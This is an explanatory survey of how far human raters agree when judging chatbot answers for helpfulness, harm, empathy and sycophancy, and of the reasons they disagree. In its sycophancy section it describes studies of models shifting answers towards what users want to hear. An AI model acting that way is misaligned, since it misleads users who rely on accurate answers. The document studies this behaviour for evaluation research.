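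Anthropic reported lower agreement in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one or, when they were trying to provoke the model, the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.26, which they called poor compared with similar projects.

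But OpenAI measured agreement within one group of raters, while Anthropic measured it between crowdworkers and researchers. The crowdworkers had also written the prompts, so they knew what they wanted from an answer, while the researchers had to guess. The researchers suspected their sample was unusually hard, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. However, Anthropic had already dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have made agreement easier.

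To evaluate its Llama 2 models, Meta had three raters judge each comparison on a seven-point scale, using about 4,000 prompts. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports AC2 values between 0.37 and 0.55, depending on which two models the raters compared. Agreement was lowest for evenly matched models, such as the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, where the Llama model won 36 per cent of comparisons and tied 31.5 per cent. Agreement was highest when one model was clearly better, as when raters compared a mid-sized Llama 2 model with Falcon, an older open model.

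This is partly what we should expect. Two people chosen at random will agree 82 per cent of the time if nine people in ten would prefer the same answer, but only 52 per cent of the time if six in ten would. The choice of coefficient may also contribute, because skewed labels raise Gwet's coefficients, and a clear winner would have skewed the labels if Meta recorded the ratings by model.

Newer datasets don't show a clear improvement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five raters compared a model's next turn in a conversation with one by a professional script writer. They scored how well the content and style matched, and whether the model's turn was reasonable. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the items. (Unanimity is hard to reach. If five raters each independently choose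 the more common of two labels three times in four, they will all agree on only 24 per cent of items.) As with Llama 2, agreement was highest where the right judgement was obvious, in this case on two kinds of test item the researchers had added: random replies and rephrased versions of the writer's own turn.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support users' ability to make their own decisions, found similarly modest agreement. Its 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers, with an average of 5.2 ratings per answer. Alpha between one rater and the mean of the others was 0.32. Means are steadier than single ratings, so agreement between two individual raters would probably have been lower.

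*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports higher agreement. Participants rated conversations from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction, and AC2 ranged from 0.52 to 0.87, with a mean of 0.72. Meta also used AC2, but for a different task. Participants here rated each conversation by itself, and the researchers combined the answers to several questions into one score before computing agreement, which cancels out some of the inconsistency. If most participants gave scores of 4 or 5, the skew would also have raised AC2.

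Averaging across raters can make an even larger difference. Some studies report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), which concerns model-written interpretations for qualitative research, this was between 0.49 and 0.55 for one person's ratings but acceptable for the average of several people's. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the standard formula for the average of *k* raters is

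reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A single-rater value of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.75 with three raters and 0.91 with ten, without anyone agreeing more than before.

### Harmlessness

OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, it dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answers. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

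Anthropic kept a broad question for its red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers attacked a model in conversation and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 conversations, on the same scale, for how successfully the attacker had made the model "say something bad".

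Fleiss's kappa for the three reviewers and the attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and all others as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings. They describe these results as poor to fair agreement.

The Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 understates how much the raters agreed, because it ignores the order of the scores. Merging the categories removes disagreements between a 3 and a 4, but a 2 against a 3 still counts as a full disagreement. The attackers may have lowered agreement because they were judging their own work and knew what they had been trying to get the model to say.

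Two more recent safety datasets report measures that can't be compared directly with these. For *AnswerCarefully* (2025), a Japanese dataset, three people rated answers, and the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. Correlation doesn't reflect consistent differences in strictness. If one rater always scored answers a point lower than another, their correlation would be a perfect 1, even though they never gave the same score.

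*CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark for how safely models tailor their answers to individual students, had ten experts rate answers from 1 to 5 and reports an intraclass correlation of 0.87. The benchmark uses the average of the ten ratings as its reference score. If 0.87 is the reliability of that average, the formula above implies a reliability of about 0.40 for one expert's ratings. If 0.87 is the reliability of one expert's ratings, the average would have a reliability of nearly 0.99.

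### Why agreement depends on which model is rated

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) sent 726 prompts designed to elicit harm to four models that accept images as well as text. Seventeen trained raters scored the 2,904 answers from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written them. Each answer received about 16 ratings.

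| Model | Prompts that drew a harmful answer | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.818 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.794 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.689 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.534 |
| All four | 33% | 0.799 |

One possible reason for these differences is the prevalence effect, which lowers alpha when a model's answers are all much the same. Suppose raters are equally consistent on two models, with ratings of each answer typically scattering by half a point around its average (a variance of 0.25). If one model's answers range widely from harmless to harmful, with a variance of 1, alpha will be about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. If the other model refuses almost everything, its answers might have a variance of only 0.25, and alpha will be about 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50.

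Pooling answers from different models can raise alpha further. If the average scores of these two models are two points apart, alpha for the combined set will be about 0.87, higher than for either model alone, because it now also reflects raters' agreement on which model is better. In Van Doren and Ford's study, the overall alpha of 0.799 is likewise higher than the average of the four separate values, 0.709. A model's own alpha is therefore the better measure of how reliably raters can judge its answers.

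Claude's alpha may be low because few of its answers were harmful, which left little variety in the ratings. Another explanation, from Van Doren and Ford, is that over half the disagreements about Claude were between the label for outright refusals and the label for answers that engaged with the prompt but did no harm. Those disagreements would have lowered alpha only if the calculation treated a refusal as a separate level below 1. If both labels counted as a 1, lack of variety is the more likely cause. Neither explanation works for Pixtral, which gave plenty of harmful answers. Many of the disagreements about Pixtral were over how severe the harm was.

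Meta's safety ratings show the opposite pattern. Three raters scored each model's answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). Touvron and colleagues report agreement between 0.70 and 0.95, measured by Gwet's AC1 or AC2. Agreement was higher for models that rarely broke the rules, such as Llama 2 (average AC2 of 0.92), than for models that often did, such as Vicuna.

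The different coefficients could explain most of this contradiction, since skewed labels tend to lower alpha and raise Gwet's coefficients. Even two raters who each flagged answers at random would have an AC1 of 0.92 if they flagged 4 per cent of them, which is close to the violation rate of one of the Llama 2 models. The comparison is rough, because Meta's raters also had to distinguish between safe answers of different quality. Still, the two studies together don't show whether a cautious model's answers are easier or harder to judge than a reckless one's.

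### Empathy in human replies

The most detailed evidence on tone comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). The study used 200 text conversations in which one party described a personal difficulty and the other offered support. Fifty came from each of four datasets, each with its own framework for rating empathy. The supporters were all human, so the study measures agreement about human replies.

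| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Scale | Mean expert kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowdworkers discussing an emotional event | 3 | Five-point | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health, with one reply | 3 | Three-point | 0.46 |
| Perceived Empathy | A personal story, with one written reply | 9 | Seven-point | 0.60 |
| Lend an Ear | Live chats about a problem at work | 6 | Five-point | 0.55 |

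Three of the study's authors served as experts: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each answered all 21 questions independently, producing 1,050 labels. Alpha among the three ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across questions, with a median of 0.55. Kumar and colleagues consider this a lower bound on what experts could achieve, because communication researchers normally practise with a coding scheme until they agree well enough, and these experts had only a brief overview.

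They also compared the experts with crowdworkers and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using quadratically weighted kappa. The table shows results for ten of the 21 questions. The expert column gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts, while the other two columns compare Gemini and the crowd with the median of the experts' ratings.

| What the rater judged | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
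|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
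| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Experts agreed most about behaviour they could point to in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed less about whether a reply showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to raters having to guess at intentions and feelings that a transcript doesn't contain.

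Two questions don't fit this explanation well. Whether a reply is easy to understand has little to do with anyone's hidden feelings, yet that question had the lowest agreement in the table. If nearly all the replies were easy to understand, the lack of variety alone could have lowered kappa. Experts agreed fairly well on the other question, whether a reply would make someone feel understood, even though it requires a guess about feelings. But it is one of nine questions in a group that also asks about feeling validated, affirmed, accepted and seen, and the experts' answers to almost all of these overlapped heavily. They may have been agreeing on a general impression of warmth each time.

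Crowdworkers agreed much less with the experts, with a median kappa of 0.33 across the 21 questions, and their average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of them. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts and one crowdworker considered this dismissive, but three other crowdworkers labelled it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration and demonstrating understanding. Averaging the crowd's ratings didn't close the gap. An hour of training for the crowdworkers who had labelled the EPITOME conversations didn't close it either, though each of those conversations had only one crowd label.

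Gemini's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' 0.58 with each other. The comparison favours Gemini because the median of three experts is a more stable reference than any one of them. Gemini also received written guidance on empathy and three expert-scored examples, which the crowdworkers did not. Its kappa was only 0.17 for recognising when a supporter dismissed someone's emotions, and versions of GPT-4o and Claude did no better. The overall median does not show this weakness, which could matter a great deal in a system meant to detect poor emotional support.

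The experts' agreement doesn't settle who judged empathy correctly. For six of the questions, the people who had shared their troubles rated how the replies made them feel. The crowd's median kappa with these people was 0.33, and the experts' was only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated the ratings of both the recipients and the crowd. Weighted kappa falls when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the replies in the same order, so the experts' lower ratings may explain part of the gap. Even so, the experts' agreement with each other is weak evidence that they measured whether people felt heard.

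### Sycophancy in model answers

The closest studies to work on the tone of model outputs are those of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Rater agreement in these studies varies with how much interpretation the question needs.

In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three of the paper's authors each labelled 200 outputs from models that handle both text and images. Fleiss's kappa was 0.87 for whether the answer was sycophantic, and the same for whether the model's written reasoning was. The raters agreed much less on which type of drift the reasoning showed, with a kappa of between 0.35 and 0.46 for each pair of raters on 60 to 67 items.

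*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) splits the judgement into three conditions. Three raters, two of them authors, independently labelled 48 interactions.

| What the rater judged | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave a cue to what they wanted to hear | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| The model shifted towards it | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| The answer became worse as a result | 87.5% | 0.72 |
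| Final label: sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate | 86.1% | 0.67 |

Raters agreed least about the user's cue, surprisingly, since it appears in the prompt. This is partly because the labels for the cue were skewed. Expected disagreement, calculated from the table, was about 0.36 for the cue and 0.45 for the worsening of the answer, so the labels for the cue were less evenly spread. If they had been as evenly spread as those for the worsening of the answer, the same raw agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.57, closing roughly 40 per cent of the gap between 0.46 and 0.72. The rest of the gap reflects more frequent disagreement about the cue, though 48 items are too few to measure it precisely.

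Two other studies report only raw agreement between people. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three of the five authors judged whether each of 300 answers suggested that the user had done something wrong, and agreed 75.2 per cent of the time on average. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), pairs of raters read 160 conversations and recorded whether each of several considerations appeared. They agreed on 72.9 per cent of these yes-or-no labels.

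Many of these raters had written the definitions they were applying, so they may have shared an understanding that the written rubric didn't convey. The 2019 authors seem to have done so, since they agreed with each other far more often than with hired raters. Agreement among authors shows that a distinction is clear to the people who devised it, but other raters may find it harder to apply.

### Which figures can be compared

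| Quality | Study | Raters per item | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and summaries | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Authors, compared in pairs | Best of four | 60% raw |
| Helpfulness | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Contractors, compared in pairs | Better of two | 72.6% and 77.3% raw |
| Helpfulness and harm | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | A crowdworker, compared with researchers | Better of two | 63% raw |
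| Helpfulness | Touvron and colleagues | 3 | Seven-point comparison | AC2 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Content, style and reasonableness | Subasic and colleagues | 5 | Two, three or five levels | Cohen's kappa 0.33 |
| Accuracy, clarity and satisfaction | *Clarify User Expertise* | Several participants | Five-point, combined questions | AC2 0.52 to 0.87 |
| Support for user agency | *HumanAgencyBench* | 5.2 on average | Numeric score | Alpha 0.32, one rater against the mean of the others |
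| Success of attacks | Ganguli and colleagues | 3 reviewers and the attacker | Five-point, then two categories | Fleiss's kappa 0.32, then 0.49 |
| Harm | Van Doren and Ford | About 16 | Five-point | Alpha 0.799 |
| Safety | Touvron and colleagues | 3 | Five-point | AC1 or AC2 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Safety for students | *CASTLE* | 10 experts | Five-point | Intraclass correlation 0.87 |
| Empathy of human replies | Kumar and colleagues | 3 experts | Three, five or seven levels | Alpha 0.29 to 0.78 |
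| Sycophancy | *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* | 3, two of them authors | Three categories | Alpha 0.67 |
| Sycophancy | *Talked Out of the Truth* | 3 authors | Yes or no | Fleiss's kappa 0.87 |
| Sycophancy | *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | 3 authors | Categories | 75.2% raw |
| Considerations raised | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | 2 | Yes or no | 72.9% raw |

Agreement is safest to compare within a study, where the same raters answered different questions about the same items. For example, Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed more about advice than about validation in the Lend an Ear conversations. Comparing one of their frameworks with another is riskier, because the conversations and the scales both differ.

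The early preference figures are the easiest to compare between studies, because the options were roughly balanced and we can correct for the number of options. After that correction, the 2019 authors and InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed about equally well. Anthropic's figure uses the same two-way choice as OpenAI's, but it describes agreement between groups, so it should be compared with the 38 and 46 per cent from 2019. The raw figures for sycophancy look similar but aren't comparable, because yes-or-no labels may be heavily skewed. If 85 per cent of the labels in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* were "no", 72.9 per cent agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

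The two red-team studies measured agreement differently, so the higher figure in 2025 doesn't show that people had become better at recognising harm since 2022. Ganguli and colleagues' 0.32 was calculated without using the order of the scores, and comes from reviewers and attackers judging how successful an attack was. Van Doren and Ford's 0.799 comes from trained raters using a defined harm scale, and pools ratings of four models whose answers differed greatly in harmfulness.

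Meta's two rows use the same family of coefficients and the same number of raters, and agreement is much higher on safety than on helpfulness. However, the helpfulness raters compared two answers, often from closely matched models, while the safety raters judged one answer at a time, and most of the models seldom broke the rules. These differences would make Gwet's coefficients higher for safety even if people found the two qualities equally hard to judge.

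## Why raters disagree

Two people may label the same chatbot answer differently for four main reasons. One of them may have misread the answer or clicked the wrong button. The task or rubric may be unclear, so that they were answering different questions. The answer may lie close to the line between two labels. Or they may want different things from a chatbot. The conflicting labels look the same in all four cases, so researchers need more evidence to tell which reason applies.

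| Source of disagreement | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A slip or lapse of attention | The same rater labels the item differently when they see it again |
| An unclear task or rubric | Raters agree more once someone adds the missing context or settles the wording |
| An answer near the borderline | Raters agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on middling ones |
| A difference of taste or values | Raters repeat their own labels but still differ from each other, perhaps along group lines |

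None of these tests is conclusive. A careful rater may label a borderline answer differently the second time, which looks like carelessness, and a rater who consistently misreads a criterion looks like one with a firm opinion.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as the item's true value plus error from three sources: the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies, and momentary noise. They illustrate this with two people who check the same factual claims twice. On whether vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures, one answers "true" and the other "false" both times, because only one of them has medical knowledge. On whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, both first answer "true", but one of them answers "false" the second time. The second round alone would show the same split on both claims, though the causes differ.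 For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let each rater have their own true value, so a stable difference between raters need not be an error.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Suppose two raters have exactly the same opinions, but each gives an unintended answer to one yes-or-no question in ten. Each will repeat their own label 82 per cent of the time when asked again (0.9² + 0.1²), and they will also agree with each other 82 per cent of the time. So we shouldn't expect raters to agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, and only a lower rate is evidence of lasting differences between them.

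Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, measured how well experts agreed with themselves and with each other. Five experts judged a drug-discovery assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities, and five of the questions appeared twice. On the repeats, the experts gave the same label as they had the first time in 82 per cent of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Weighted kappa between different experts averaged 0.59. If the labels were similarly spread in both comparisons, about three quarters of the disagreement between experts (0.31 out of 0.41) would have remained even if they had all held the same views. Five repeated questions are too few to estimate this share precisely, and the experts may have remembered some of their earlier labels.

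Preference labels can be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters favoured the same answer 68 per cent of the time after three days. The rate was 74 per cent for answers they had first called "much better" and 59 per cent for those they had called "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been only to "about the same". We would expect this gap between strong and slight preferences if people waver most over close calls, but with 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, it could be due to chance. The raters were judging answers to their own queries, written with their personal details, so the study can't show whether other people would have disagreed with them more often than they disagreed with themselves.

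Not all inconsistency comes from carelessness. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for plain mistakes in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first compared the original raters' choices with those of eight reward models. Then three new raters labelled 160 of these comparisons and explained their choices. Unlike the original raters, they could answer that both responses were good or both bad.

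In about 7 per cent of the dataset, all eight reward models scored the original rater's choice below the alternative. Where most of the new raters also rejected that choice, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64 per cent of the cases to mislabelling. In one, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other suggestions, and the original rater preferred the answer that suggested board games again. Clear mistakes within that 7 per cent can make up at most about 5 per cent of all the labels.

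Yeh and colleagues attributed 37 per cent of the disagreements among the three new raters to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29 per cent to different criteria, 28 per cent to highly subjective questions (such as requests for travel recommendations), and only 2 per cent to mislabelling. Having to write an explanation may have made these raters more careful, so such mistakes could be more common in ordinary labelling.

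*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading was more common among raters who agreed, which fits the idea that inattention causes some disagreement. But going back and forth between the two answers at least twice was more common among raters who disagreed. Those raters were probably struggling to choose rather than rushing.

### Unclear criteria and missing context

The five experts in Granqvist and colleagues' study rated, among other qualities, whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope and used its abilities appropriately. They all had the same written definition, but the number of answers each expert marked "below target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30. Granqvist and colleagues attribute this mainly to different readings of the rubric. Repeat labels might not have revealed the problem, so the way to check is to settle the wording and collect new labels.

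Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend using a small pilot to find out whether disagreements come from errors in the task design or ambiguities in the labelling scheme, and whether further clarification would resolve them or the task really depends on personal judgement. However, a clearer rule can also produce agreement by stopping people from using their judgement. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers seeking high agreement defined violence on television so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If disagreement disappears under a new rule, the rule may have cleared up the raters' confusion, or it may have led them to label something other than the quality the researchers wanted to measure.

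Missing context in the user's prompt can have a similar effect. The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, in which physicians decide whether a model's response meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case was one response checked against one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases. Because they marked criteria "met" about 77 per cent of the time, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37.

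For some of the prompts, physicians had separately recorded whether there was any uncertainty and what kind it was.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Cases in dispute | Odds of a dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) by about two and a half, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Physicians who know the medical evidence is unsettled can still agree on whether a response admits it. But if they don't know the patient's age or symptoms, each has to imagine a patient, and they may imagine different ones.

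The comparison doesn't prove that supplying the missing details would make physicians agree more, because nobody supplied them and collected new labels. The criteria may also be part of the explanation. Disagreement was highest, at 30 per cent, on whether a response sought necessary context, and that criterion naturally applies most often to prompts that lack context. The three categories of uncertainty also explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

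### Answers near the borderline

Raters can disagree about borderline answers even if their standards are almost the same. Suppose Ana passes any answer worth at least 5 out of 10, and Ben passes any answer worth at least 6. They both fail a 3 and pass a 9, but they disagree about a 5.5. How often they disagree depends on how many of the answers fall between 5 and 6. This is why Meta's raters agreed less when they compared evenly matched models, and it probably accounts for many of the disagreements that Yeh and colleagues attributed to different thresholds.

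In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 1.9 per cent of cases where the response had a pass rate above 94 per cent, but on 38.5 per cent of cases where the pass rate was below half. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on those in between. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured quality using the physicians' own labels, so a response on which physicians split will have a middling pass rate whatever the cause of the split. When they calculated quality without the case in question, the effect remained but explained only 3 per cent of the variation.

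Medicine has better evidence that people are also less consistent with themselves on borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite studies of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses matched the reference standard 75 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time for atypia, a category between harmless tissue and cancer. When pathologists reviewed the same atypia cases again, they repeated their own diagnosis just 53 per cent of the time. A small change in how someone weighs the evidence can easily move a borderline case into another category, though it won't alter the diagnosis of an obvious cancer.

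### Personal judgement and momentary noise

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to work out how much each source contributed to the labels in HealthBench. They coded each label as 1 if the physician marked the criterion "met" and 0 otherwise, and modelled it as

label = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's ease + remainder

They then estimated how much each part varied.

| Part of the label | Variance | Share |
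|---|---|---|
| Physician's leniency | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion's ease | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest overall. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Which physician labels a case could still matter considerably. One physician might be strict about emergency warnings and relaxed about tone, and another the reverse. If their average leniency were identical, the model would put all of their differences into the remainder.

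The remainder also includes differences between responses that physicians agree about. If two physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between those responses goes into the remainder, because the model has no term for the individual case. Two labels for the same case differ about 22 per cent of the time, so the variance within cases is half of that, or about 0.11, which is around 60 per cent of the total variance of 0.18. By this estimate, just under 60 of the remainder's 81.8 percentage points come from physicians disagreeing, and a little over 20 come from differences between responses that they agreed about. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore overstate the noise in physicians' judgement when they attribute the whole remainder to it.

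Even the part that is disagreement could have two causes. Suppose one physician passes a response and another fails it. The second physician might fail it every time because they consider it dangerously vague, or they might pass it nine times out of ten and have been tired on this occasion. Each physician labelled each case only once, so the data would be the same either way. Adding physicians would show how widely opinion was split, but only repeat labels can show whether each physician would give the same answer again. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that momentary noise could make up 20 to 40 per cent of the remainder, but they base this on the repeated biopsy readings and acknowledge that HealthBench has no data to test it.

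Rates of disagreement among physicians did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. A model given a numerical summary of each case's full text predicted which cases physicians would disagree on no better than chance.

### Differences of taste

When people choose between chatbot answers, much of the disagreement seems to be about style. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues converted each pair's scores into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's. They also included pairs that the published version of HelpSteer2 had left out because raters disagreed too much.

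Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as "diverging" if raters preferred different answers, unless all of them gave only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

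To find out why raters disagree, researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of cause. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
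| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity, or how much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

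The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Sensible people could prefer either the answer that goes through the considerations in 356 words or the one that explains in 53 words that it depends on the person.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not rater error. They may be right, but their categories of causes don't prove it. They assigned the causes themselves by reading the answers, and the raters hadn't explained their choices. Agreement between the authors (kappa) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, though two authors counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh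 differently, and no category covers a rater who clicked the wrong button. Zhang and colleagues also didn't apply the categories to pairs on which raters agreed. Many of those pairs probably differ in length too, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement.

Occasional slips can also produce many diverging pairs. If four raters all prefer the same answer, but each accidentally picks the other 10 per cent of the time, at least one will dissent on about 34 per cent of pairs. Kappa would still be about 0.64, much higher than MultiPref's 0.268, so slips at that rate can't be the whole explanation. Either the raters wavered much more often or they had different tastes. Nobody asked them to repeat their choices, so it's unclear which.

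Reward models are poor at detecting these splits between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained several on the two datasets. One of them, trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels, scored the answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on the winner, and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong and opposite preferences. The average gap was 0.86 points for pairs that most raters called a tie.

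Giving each answer a single score doesn't have to cause this. The usual reward model, a Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer the first answer, so it could represent an even split by giving both answers the same score. But even when Zhang and colleagues trained such models on every rater's label, not only the majority's choice, the size of the gap between scores identified diverging pairs no better than chance. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer did somewhat better. On MultiPref, one of these ranked a diverging pair above an agreed one 61.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and it predicted preferences as well as the standard model.

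An automated judge had the same problem. On MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8 per cent of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1 per cent). A developer who relies on such a judge or reward model could tune a chatbot to one group's preferred length or style without knowing that other users dislike it.

### Differences between groups of raters

If values cause some of the disagreement, people with similar backgrounds might label alike. Most datasets have only three to five raters per item, too few to check this. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of race and age groups. All of them labelled the same 350 conversations, in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation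 the same label, which left 104 labels per conversation. A second set of 990 conversations had raters from the United States and India.

In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they get back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters labelled this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. But they chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably smaller in most of the others. The Black raters also disagreed among themselves, as nearly a third didn't call the reply unsafe.

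In both sets of conversations, Homan and colleagues found that race, gender and age affected ratings in combination, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was. Only ten raters were Indigenous, however, so that result may not hold for Indigenous people in general.

The way the researchers cleaned and combined the labels makes it harder to separate differences in values from noise. They treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign of unreliability. They inspected flagged raters' responses before removing anyone, but people with sincere minority views were still more likely to be flagged. They also recorded a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 safety questions. A rater who accidentally answered "yes"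 to 1 per cent of questions would wrongly mark about 15 per cent of safe conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish sincere differences of belief from rater error or poor task design.

The disagreement between experts and the crowd looks less like random error. Google's safety experts and the crowd's majority labelled 34 per cent of the 350 conversations differently. In 30 per cent, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. Accidental clicks are unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. The experts, who write the safety guidelines, were probably applying a stricter standard.

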